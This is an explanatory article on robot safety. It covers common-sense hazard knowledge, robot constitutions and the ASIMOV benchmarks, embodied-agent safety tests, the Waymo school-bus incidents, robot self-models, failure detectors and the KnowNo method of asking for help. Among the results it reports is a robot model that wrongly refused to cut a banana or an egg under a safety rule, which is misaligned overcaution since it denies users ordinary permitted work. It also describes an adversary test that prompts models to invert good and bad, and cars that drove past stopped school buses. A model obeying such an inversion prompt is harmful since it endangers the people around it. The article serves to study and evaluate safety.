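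Long jobs are difficult for robots partly because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. A robot that succeeds at each of 20 steps 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole job only 36% of the time. To complete it 95% of the time, it has to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time. Real robots can do better by trying again, and a missed grasp of an empty plate delays the job by only a few seconds. But each new attempt brings new contact with the surroundings, and some steps can't be retried, such as lowering a full mug of hot tea into an old woman's hands.

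## Giving a robot common sense about everyday hazards and rules

A robot can hand over a mug with perfect control of its speed and force and still scald someone, because the tea is too hot or her hands are too weak to hold it. To avoid this sort of harm, it needs common sense, of which there are three kinds:

- how objects behave, for example that tea keeps moving when the mug stops;
- what harms people, and which people, for example that a drink an adult finds pleasantly hot can burn a child;
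- what social and legal rules expect, for example that nobody should move another person's medicines without asking.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot told to "clean the kitchen" isn't told not to mix bleach with ammonia. Both are ordinary cleaning products, but together they give off toxic gas. Switching off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance and dangerous at most other times.

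A depth camera can't detect these hazards because the relevant information is on a bottle's label or in a maintenance schedule. It also can't detect the danger posed by the uncut blueberry or the blanket on the heater.

There are too many combinations of objects and circumstances for anyone to list all such hazards. A home with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible groups of three, and the list grows further with the people present, the time of day and what happened earlier. For example, Sinha and colleagues mention a container that becomes unsafe to grip in some ways after somebody loosens its lid. Almost all of these combinations are harmless, but someone would have to check them to find the few that are not.

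Some of this knowledge is much easier to learn from experience than the rest. If a robot misjudges how slippery a plate is, the plate falls and the mistake is obvious. But it can't learn by trial and error that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas without risking poisoning someone. If it breaks a social rule, it may never find out, because the person it offended may just leave the room. Social and legal rules also vary between households and countries, so the robot has to learn at least some of them from the people it lives or works with.

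### Ways of supplying the knowledge

The oldest approach is to write rules by hand, such as "keep open containers of liquid above 60 °C at least half a metre from anyone's face". An engineer can test such a rule, and simple software can enforce it within milliseconds. But rules like this cover only hazards that somebody thought of, and the robot still has to recognise an open container and measure the liquid's temperature. Hand-written rules therefore suit a short list of severe hazards with clear triggers.

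A knowledge base stores facts as linked statements, such as "bleach reacts with ammonia" and "this glass cleaner contains ammonia". A program can combine these to work out that the robot shouldn't mix bleach with this cleaner. The Cyc project began building a knowledge base in 1984, largely by hand, and later researchers built KnowRob specifically for robots. People can trace a conclusion back to the facts behind it and correct any errors. Knowledge bases work well for matters that manufacturers and pharmacists already document, such as which chemicals or medicines do not mix, but less well for things that nobody bothers to write down. A robot also can't use one to find out what is in an unlabelled spray bottle.

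Large language and vision models learned much of this common sense in training, because people have written a lot about babies, bleach and heaters. They can respond sensibly even to combinations no one listed. But a model's answer may change with the wording of the question or the angle of the camera, and nobody can look up which facts it is missing.

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers include with every request to a robot's AI model. The model interprets the rules, so a rule against harming living things can protect a cat even if no rule mentions cats. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) write rules down even though models already have some common sense, because models differ in what they have learned, and the small, fast ones that robots often need may have learned too little.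 People can also read a constitution and adapt it to the place where the robot works. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever somebody comes near, but a hospital robot that did this would be useless.

Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy took a different approach in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). They trained a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a given action. It compresses camera images into a list of numbers z. A second network gives each z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative when the scene shows a failure such as a spilled bag. In simplified form, they then calculated a value V for each situation:

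V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

Here f(z, a) is the situation the world model predicts after action a, and V(z) is the worst margin the robot will face from now on if it always chooses the safest action. If V is negative, the model predicts that the robot can no longer prevent the failure, even if nothing has spilled yet. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action, can allow the action if V stays positive afterwards and otherwise replace it with the safest one available. The team used such a filter to stop a real robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag.

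With a filter of this kind, the tea robot could slow down before a bend instead of reacting once tea is already spilling, without anyone having to write equations for sloshing liquid. Someone still has to collect examples of failures, though, and a network trained on pictures of spilled bags won't learn about allergies. The method is therefore best at teaching a robot how objects behave.

A builder can combine these approaches, and probably should. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard has to get through every slice to cause an accident. This only works if the safeguards fail in different situations. A constitution and the model that interprets it, for example, both fail if the model doesn't recognise the heater.

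### The ASIMOV benchmark and its constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025 to test how well language and vision models recognise undesirable actions. They generated the dangerous scenes because staging them would be unsafe.

For the picture questions, the team started with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, and desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each context. For example, using the chainsaw to cut off a table leg is fine for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but not for a robot butler clearing the table. Because the answer could often be guessed from the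 text alone, the team also wrote a small set of questions by hand that could be answered only by looking at the picture. In one, the instruction is to place either a finger or a sheet of paper under the object shown.

The injury questions are based on reports from about 100 American hospital emergency departments. The reports are brief. One describes a 32-year-old man who stepped on a nail, and another a 56-year-old woman who cut her finger cleaning kitchen tongs. Gemini turned cases from 2023 into first-person scenes with safer and riskier next steps. In one scene, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway before the pupils change classes, and either puts up warning signs or leaves without them. To make some questions harder, a model added a detail that should reverse the right answer. A third part of the benchmark consists of ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

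The collection has almost three million instructions, but most are for training. The evaluation set has 2,273, and people labelled 1,140 of them. A model's alignment rate is the share of its verdicts that match the human labels.

The same process produced the constitutions. For each risky scene, Gemini also wrote a rule against the danger, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. In the most successful method, a program then went through thousands of these rules and added one only if the constitution did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. Finally, the team "auto-amended" the rules. A model invented a situation in which following a rule led to a bad result, amended the rule to handle it, and repeated the process. Asimov's First Law, for instance, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended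 version tells the robot to minimise harm.

The team tried 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported a top alignment rate of 84.3%, averaged over a normal test and an "adversary" test. In the adversary test, the model is prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
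| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules after two amendments | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal use, the winning constitution improved on no constitution by only about four points. Most of its advantage comes from the adversary test, in which a model without rules has no other guidance. Even the four points may overstate the benefit, because the researchers asked the model without rules whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. The winner is also about 298,000 characters long, which is a lot of text for a robot to process before acting. The 32-rule constitution in the table has 12,545 characters and scores only two points less on average. Amending the rules had mixed effects.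 Five rounds of amendments raised another 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, whereas ten rounds made Asimov's laws worse.

On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90% without a constitution, and a list of six generated rules raised Gemini's score to 94.7%. These questions have only 163 human labels, so chance could move a score by four or five points in either direction, and the exact ranking means little. Gemini also generated most of the questions and was the main model tested, which might have favoured it, though the human labels limit this bias.

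The team also had the system judge instructions during a live video call. It correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. But it also objected to cutting a banana, under a rule to protect fragile items, and to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The researchers treat whether to cut the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. Objecting to cutting the banana was plainly a mistake, and it shows that a model needs common sense to apply rules meant to give it common sense.

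### Pictures, bodies and actions

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, and tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on it. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must choose the most likely injury and its severity, then predict what would happen if the robot told the grandmother.

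The three strongest models chose the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. Judging actions was harder. The top scores were 74% for what an action would do to the risk and 66% for how severe the injury would be afterwards. If a home robot met ten such scenes a day and recognised the danger in 92.3% of them, it would misjudge about five a week. (Most days at home are less eventful than a benchmark drawn from hospital reports.)

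Video was even harder for some models. Accuracy in recognising risks was 27 points lower on video than on text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, perhaps partly because Google's video generator made the clips. Gemini's estimates of the last moment when somebody could have prevented the injury were within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average.

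The worst results came from questions about the robot's own body. A prompt might specify that each arm can lift 10 kg, or that the gripper is a simple clamp and unbalanced objects will rotate out of it. The model then had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, the answers broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often the limits set by the gripper's shape and type.

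These questions have no separate human score. Five people labelled each text scene and each video, and the researchers discarded any that the labellers disagreed on too much. People therefore find the remaining questions fairly clear, which makes the errors more worrying.

Google has used these tests to develop its own robot models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), its first report on them, found that the robot version judged safety about as well as the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that constitutions helped. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports the best results so far on pointing tasks with safety limits, after extra training for these tasks. In July 2026 the company released Gemini Robotics 2, in which a reasoning model called ER 2 plans the task and a vision-language-action model carries it out.

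In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) call the model Google's safest. They report that it follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models, and that it stopped a humanoid when a person came near. It could also identify when something happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 50 ml a second, stopping that late would add 48 ml to the mug and raise the level by about 1 cm.

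These are the company's own results, and its model card is more cautious than its launch post. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids using the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Anyone building a robot to serve hot tea to a frail woman should assume that the ban applies.

### Tests in which the system has to act

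Answering questions about a hazard is easier than avoiding it. *SafeAgentBench*, by Sheng Yin, Xianghe Pang and colleagues, tested agents on 750 household tasks, many of them hazardous, in a simulated home. A language model planned the steps and the simulator carried them out. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that the researchers described in detail, and changing the language model made little difference.

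IS-Bench, which *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) describes as a test of interactive safety, gives an agent harmless instructions, and the danger arises while the agent carries them out. The test has 161 simulated scenarios and checks whether the agent takes each precaution at the right time, such as clearing flammable things off the stove before lighting it. Checking only the final state would not show which precaution was missed, since a fire might have started because the agent didn't clear the stove or because it didn't turn off the burner. Models prompted to think about safety took more precautions but often completed fewer tasks.

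*AGENTSAFE* gives simulated agents 9,900 instructions based on 1,350 hazardous tasks. It examines perception, planning and execution separately to find where an agent goes wrong, because an agent that fails to see a knife needs a different repair from one that sees it and plans badly.

In Butter-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in October 2025, a language model controls a real robot vacuum cleaner that does office errands such as finding and delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble with planning multi-step routes and with social understanding. A model that Google had trained specifically for robots did no better. Butter-Bench measures practical sense more than safety, but it gives a clear human baseline, which most hazard tests lack.

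| Task | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the likely injury from a description | ASIMOV-2.0 | 92.3% (average of three models) |
| Judge what an action does to the risk | ASIMOV-2.0 | 74% (top models) |
| Point to objects without breaking the robot's limits | ASIMOV-2.0 | 61.4% (best general model) |
| Refuse a detailed hazardous task | SafeAgentBench | 10% (most cautious agent) |
| Run errands with a real robot | Butter-Bench | 40% (best model; people 95%) |

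These scores come from different models and tests, so the size of the drop from one row to the next means little. But there are good reasons to expect a gap between knowing and acting. Test questions identify the hazard. A question about leaving a blanket on a heater mentions the heater, but a robot tidying a living room has to notice by itself that the white panel under the window is one. Sometimes the hazard is out of sight, and the robot would have to look for it. It also has to act in the right order, because moving a towel away from the stove doesn't help if the towel has already caught fire.

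Another reason is that models train heavily to follow instructions, so refusing one goes against much of what they have learned. Even if the planner chooses a safe plan, the vision-language-action model may carry it out badly. For example, it might spill a full mug because it learned to carry mugs from recordings in which every mug was empty.

Developers can now measure the gap better with ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model intervenes. Parada (2026) announced it together with the new models in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planning model has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close or hardware fails, keep the action model from attempting tasks it can't do, and ask for help when an instruction is unclear. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing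 deployed robots, objects that such a test assesses the model but doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) present open-source software that automates setting up, running and ending physical tests. They tried it on six policies based on leading language models. Such tools matter because safety results from simulators often don't hold outside the laboratory, as the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns. The survey also notes that researchers can't ethically run the most dangerous tests on real people.

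### Whether larger models are closing the gap

People who expect scale to solve the problem can point to progress. In ASIMOV-2.0, larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same company, and models broke fewer physical limits when they had more time to reason. After Jindal and colleagues gave one of Google's robot models extra training on just 200 examples, it broke fewer limits than any of the leading general models.

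Models also seem to be improving on the injury questions. In early 2025 the leading models scored about 90% on questions with two possible answers, and in September 2025 their successors averaged 92.3% on questions with four. Guessing would score 50% on the first set and 25% on the second. Subtracting those amounts and rescaling gives scores of 80% and about 90%, so the share of questions that the models couldn't really answer roughly halved. The two sets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

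The action test results are also dated, because SafeAgentBench and Butter-Bench used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do much better, so a low score on either test is weak evidence about what a robot could do in late 2026. Repeating one action test with each new generation of models controlling the same robot would show whether newer models do better.

Scale also has a drawback on a robot, because larger models tend to take longer to answer. If a model reasons for two seconds while the robot moves at 1 m/s, the robot travels 2 m before it gets the answer. The smaller, faster models scored lower in these tests, sometimes by a wide margin. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 20 points below GPT-5 at recognising injuries. Scale is probably closing the gap in general knowledge of objects and injuries, but the household still has to supply facts that no public text contains, such as how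 strong the mother's grip is or where this family keeps its medicines.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Engineers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, certainly knew this rule, but in October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating reports that Waymo cars had driven past stopped buses.

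Waymo's cars had recognised the school buses and usually begun to yield. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the company had also designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a waiting car could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on before the lights had stopped flashing.

So the software contained both rules and gave the wrong one priority. A human driver understands that the bus has stopped to let children get on and off, and that driving past does not help it. A test that ended when the car stopped for the bus would have recorded a success, because the car made its mistake several seconds later.

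Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and filed a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the update did not end the problem. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote on 20 November that five incidents had occurred that month after software updates. Its lawyer described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the school day, and said the company refused.

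Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, some of them after the December recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

Later in 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that most of the incidents came after the remedy date. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, a change made after the remedy may have fixed the problem.

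Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents. It says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do so better than human drivers. The violation counts can't confirm or refute that claim because they don't include a matching count for human drivers on the same roads.

A car needs more everyday knowledge to slow down where children are likely to appear than to brake for a child already in front of it. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said in a statement on its website that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Blad reports that NHTSA is also examining whether the car's behavior, including its speed, was suitable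 for a school zone at drop-off time.

A similar request to the district's, applied to a home robot, would be that it stop serving hot drinks until a corrected version passes new tests. A builder should also test rules together, since rules that are reasonable separately, as Waymo's two were, can fail in combination.

### Serving the tea

The tea robot has to deliver a hot drink to a woman with weak hands and clear a table that has medication on it. The heat is the easier problem because a designer can quantify it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that water can cause severe burns in most adults after about two seconds at 66 °C, six seconds at 60 °C and thirty seconds at 54 °C. An old woman may burn sooner, because her skin is thinner and wet clothing holds the heat against it.

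Suppose the tea starts at 85 °C in a room at 21 °C and cools with a time constant of 35 minutes, which is plausible for an open mug. Its temperature after t minutes is then

T = 21 + 64 × e^(−t/35)

The tea cools to 60 °C after about 17 minutes and to 54 °C after about 23. Waiting helps, but tea that is pleasant to drink can still burn someone who can't get up quickly.

Changing how the robot delivers the mug is safer. A hand-written rule can forbid the robot to hand anyone a hot drink and require it to put the mug on the table beside her, no more than two-thirds full and with the handle towards her stronger hand. The robot needs a temperature sensor to apply this rule, since an ordinary camera can't reliably distinguish hot tea from lukewarm tea. A vision-language model can check things the rule doesn't cover, such as whether the table is steady, whether something is already on it and whether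 she is asleep.

The pill box is harder because the right action depends on who is at home. If the robot clears it into a cupboard, the mother may miss a dose. If it brings her the box with the tea, she may think it is time for her pills and take a second dose. The best default is to leave the box where it is and tell her so, although the table will not be completely clear. The daughter could add this to the robot's constitution as a rule about medicines. But if a three-year-old grandson is visiting, as in the ASIMOV-2.0 scene, leaving the pills within reach is the worst option. The robot therefore has to check who is in the house before it applies the rule, and check again if someone arrives.

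## Making a robot notice its own faults and limits

The robot has to check for its own faults and limits as well as for hazards in the room. The rule against handing anyone a hot drink protects the mother only while the robot is working properly. If its temperature sensor sticks at 40 °C, the robot will apply the rule to a false reading and give her scalding tea. A bent gripper finger or a request unlike anything in its training can defeat the other precautions just as easily.

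Roboticists often call this self-awareness. They use the word for a set of functions, such as comparing where a joint should be with where it is, and it implies nothing about consciousness. The functions answer three questions:

- What condition is the robot's body in?
- Is the present action going wrong?
- Is the robot competent to do this job at all? (It should settle this before it starts.)

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A robot in perfect condition can still miss a mug's handle, and a robot that picks up mugs well can still bring the wrong one.

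### Learning the shape of its own body

Many faults in a robot's body are easy to check for. A second temperature sensor, for example, reveals that the first is stuck once their readings differ by more than a few degrees. A change in the body's shape, such as a link bent in a fall, is harder to notice because the controller calculates the gripper's position from the lengths and joint positions that engineers gave it. Once the link has bent, all of those calculations are slightly wrong.

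In 2006, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot that used its eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors to work out its own shape.

1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A program generated 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the tilt.
3. The program searched for the movement about which the 15 models disagreed most, and the robot performed it.
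4. The program improved the models with the new readings and repeated the cycle, for 16 movements in all.
5. It then used the best model to find a way of walking in simulation, which the robot tried out on the floor.

Step 3 makes the method efficient by choosing movements for which the models predict different results. If two models predict the same tilt when a leg lifts, lifting that leg can't show which is right. With movements chosen this way, the program found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 or 8 when the movements were random. The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter and switched to a different gait.

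The method was still quite inaccurate. More than half the runs produced the wrong arrangement of limbs, and estimates of the damaged leg's remaining length, which was 9.7 cm, were off by 2.2 cm on average. But the candidate models tended to disagree more when the best one was further from the truth. This matters for safety because the robot can measure the disagreement but cannot directly measure the error.

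Hod Lipson, who worked on that robot, later helped develop a method that uses a camera instead of tilt sensors. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, filmed a robot arm with four joints as it moved through its range, collecting 12,000 small images with the joint angles for each. Without a blueprint of the arm, they trained a neural network to predict which points in space it occupies for any joint angles. Training reduced the difference between the predicted silhouette and the one in the image. With the finished model, the arm traced a spiral and found its way around obstacles whose positions the team had given it.

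The team then fitted a bent part to imitate damage from an overload. The predicted images no longer matched the real ones, which revealed the fault, and further training on new images made them match again. A home robot could do something similar if it could see its own arm through a camera or in a mirror.

However, a robot's model of its own body can produce images that match well and still be wrong about where the body is. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two models of the same simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the axes of the joints. Their images were about equally good, and changing the background from white to black reversed which model scored higher. But one model misplaced the end of the arm by 2.5 mm on average and the other by 34 mm, nearly half the width of a mug.

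The robot couldn't have discovered this by checking its plans against its own model. When Chen and Tan used each model to compute joint angles that would reach a target, both models predicted an error of about 0.03 mm. The real arm missed by 2.3 mm with the better model and 7.6 mm with the worse one.

A self-model therefore needs an external reference. Chen and Tan used measured positions of the end of the arm to find the joint axes. On a real arm, half of their model's predictions were within 6.4 mm of the measured position. For a model that started from the arm's nominal dimensions and was then calibrated, the corresponding figure was 11.7 mm. However, the nominal model came slightly closer in a reaching test. A builder could put a small raised point on the tea robot's charging dock and have the robot touch it every morning. If contact came more than 5 mm from the predicted place, the robot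 would stop carrying hot drinks until someone had inspected it.

### Trying out actions in simulation

A robot can also use a model of its body to simulate actions before performing them. Winfield illustrated this design with the woman walking towards a hole. In 2014, he and his colleagues tested it with small wheeled robots. One robot carried the simulator, others stood in for people, and a marked area of the floor served as the hole. About every half second, the first robot simulated some thirty possible movements, scored each for danger and chose the best. A tracking system supplied each robot's position, so the experiment tested the first robot's decisions but not its perception.

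When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot left its own route, got in the way and made the "person" turn aside. It did much worse with two, saving neither in 14 of 33 trials because it dithered between them until both had fallen in. In most of the other trials it saved one, and in a few it saved both.

The robot wavered because it compared its options afresh every half second and nothing held it to its previous choice, though some press coverage described it as fretting over whom to save. Suppose it stands midway between the two people, who will reach the hole in three seconds, and it needs two seconds to reach either of them. If it moves left for half a second and then back for half a second, it is where it started, with just enough time left to reach one person. If it sets off and turns back again, it can't save anyone.

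The obvious fix is to make the robot stick to its choice unless another option becomes better by a clear margin. If the margin is too large, the robot will keep heading for someone who has already stepped away from danger. The tea robot would need the same rule if the mother started to stand up just as a mug began to slide off the table.

Winfield's robot predicted the result of each movement well enough, but it never checked whether its movements together were leading to a rescue. To check this, a robot needs a monitor that tracks its actions as they happen.

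### Noticing that an action is going wrong

Learned policies need such a monitor even more, because they can carry on as if nothing had changed. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, for example, models kept grasping for a target that was missing.

Some checks are simple. If the gripper closes completely, it isn't holding a mug. If the load on the wrist suddenly drops by half a kilogram on the way to the armchair, the mug has gone. A builder should start with checks like these, but they only cover failures that somebody anticipated.

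*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents a more general detector, FAIL-Detect, which learns from successful runs alone. In the first stage, a network learns to score how unfamiliar each moment is. One way to do this is to train a network to copy the output of another network, which has fixed random settings, on scenes from successful runs. The copy is less accurate in unfamiliar scenes, so its error can serve as the score. In the second stage, developers score further successful runs and set a limit that most of them never cross. During use, the robot raises an alarm when the score crosses that limit.

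Because the limit comes from successful runs, it controls the rate of false alarms but doesn't guarantee that failures will be caught. If the robot smoothly carries the tea to the wrong room, every moment may resemble part of a successful run, so the failure could go undetected.

In simulation, the detector's best results averaged about 76% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag. Suppose both rates are 76% and the robot fails in 10 of 100 deliveries. The detector catches about eight of the failures and misses two, but it also raises about 22 false alarms, so roughly three in four alarms are false. This is tolerable if the robot only pauses and looks again, but a daughter who gets a phone call each time will soon switch the alarms off.

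The warning also has to come early enough for the robot to act on it. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, the best detection times were, on average, shorter than a successful run. That leaves time to abandon a grasp that has missed, but the alarm may still come after the damage, because a mug that slips from a height of 1 m hits the floor in 0.45 seconds. Detectors of this kind are therefore better suited to failures that develop over several seconds.

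*SAFE* (2025) predicts a robot's failures from the intermediate numbers that the vision-language-action model controlling it produces as it processes a scene. Patterns in these numbers distinguished runs heading for success from runs heading for failure, and the patterns were similar across tasks. The researchers trained a detector on both kinds of run to turn the numbers into a single estimate of how likely a run is to fail. They tested the detector on tasks left out of its training, in simulation and on real robots, with three such models. It offered a better trade-off between accuracy and speed than the other detectors they tried.

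*SAFE* needs recordings of failures, which are risky to collect around hot tea and frail people, while FAIL-Detect can't distinguish a harmless novelty, such as a new tablecloth, from a dangerous one. A third approach compares the movements a policy plans now with those it planned a moment ago for the same stretch of time. Large differences suggest that the policy is failing. But this approach can miss a policy that keeps opening and closing the same drawer, because its plans may be consistent.

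A general vision-language model could also watch the robot's video and judge its progress. If it made timing errors of about a second, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 does, it could report a spill but would often be too late to prevent one.

### Deciding when to ask for help

A robot that can tell it is unsure before it acts can avoid some failures by asking for help. Language models attach probabilities to their answers, but these are often badly calibrated. A model may give 90% to answers that are right only 70% of the time, so a robot that asks only when its confidence is below 90% may still act on answers that are wrong 30% of the time.

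Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with a method called KnowNo. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that replaces a single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set leaves out the right one. It works as follows:

1. **Calibration set.** The developers collect N situations of the kind the robot will meet; Ren and colleagues used 400. For each, a language model proposes four possible next steps, A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". A person marks the right one.
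2. **Score.** For each situation, the score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. If the model gave it 0.7, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the model had nearly dismissed the right answer.
3. **Threshold.** The developers choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, this comes to 340.85, so q is the 341st score.
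4. **Set of options.** In a new situation, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.
5. **Decision.** If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

This works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places in the ranking. The right option is in the set whenever that score is no higher than the 341st old score, and the chance of this is at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. The result holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a worse model leads to larger sets and more questions.

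Suppose the daughter says, "Bring my mother her tea", and the model gives 0.48 to the full mug on the table, 0.27 to making fresh tea, 0.18 to an option not listed, 0.04 to the empty mug and 0.03 to the glass. With some invented calibration scores, the result depends on the error rate she accepts:

| Accepted error rate | Position of score | Score q | Confidence needed | Options kept | Robot's response |
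|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 301st | 0.60 | 0.40 | Full mug | Brings it |
| 15% | 341st | 0.78 | 0.22 | Full mug, fresh tea | Asks which |
| 5% | 381st | 0.90 | 0.10 | Full mug, fresh tea, not listed | Asks, and allows for another answer |

The 400 situations might be unusually easy, which would make the threshold too lax. To be 99% sure that the error rate stays below 15% despite this, the developers have to calibrate for about 11%, which means using the 357th score. In jobs with several steps, the risk of error also accumulates, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole jobs and score each job by the model's lowest confidence in a right option at any step.

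Researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, most likely first, until their combined confidence reaches a set level. They tuned the simpler method to plan equally well so that they could fairly compare how many questions each method asked. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

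| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

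The method reached its targets for planning and asked questions less often than the alternative, but it still asked in two out of three kitchen tasks. The researchers made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so the robot might ask fewer questions in an ordinary household. The language model was also from 2023, and a better one should leave fewer options in the set.

More worryingly, in about one case in nine, the robot in the kitchen had the right plan but still failed to complete the task. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it selects, so it covers choosing a mug but not gripping its handle. A robot also needs a record of how well each of its skills works and under what conditions, much like the self-evaluation that Chatila and colleagues proposed.

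### When the home differs from the calibration data

The guarantee also rests on other assumptions. The description that the language model receives must be correct. If the camera misses the second mug, the right option may never appear on the list. The person who answers must also answer accurately, so the method fails if a mother says yes to everything. (Working out what people mean by such answers is a separate problem.) Above all, new situations must come from the same source as the calibration set.

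Suppose 5% of the calibration situations involved medicines, and the robot got 53% of those and 13% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.05 × 53% + 0.95 × 13% = 15%, the guaranteed rate. In the mother's home, 40% of requests involve medicines, so the error rate is 0.4 × 53% + 0.6 × 13% = 29%, nearly twice the guaranteed rate. The robot has no new fault and the threshold is the same, so KnowNo does not detect the change.

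The promise also held only on average across requests. Even in the homes that supplied the calibration data, the robot got more than half of the medicine requests wrong. The method treats all errors alike, so bringing the wrong plate counts the same as bringing a second dose of pills. A builder should calibrate separately for dangerous kinds of request, or have the robot ask whenever a request involves medicine.

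Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration data in the home where it will work. At 20 requests a day, collecting 400 situations would take 20 days, and someone would have to tell the robot what each request meant. That is a lot to ask of a family, but it is probably the best option for a household with unusual habits.

The family can also check whether the promise still holds. A robot with a true error rate of 15% will make 15 or more errors in only about one of every 200 batches of 50 requests. A household that counts that many in 50 requests should assume that its requests differ from the calibration data and stop treating the robot's silence as a sign of confidence. This check works only if people notice the errors, and a wrong pill is much harder to notice than a wrong mug.

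### How a driverless car dragged a pedestrian

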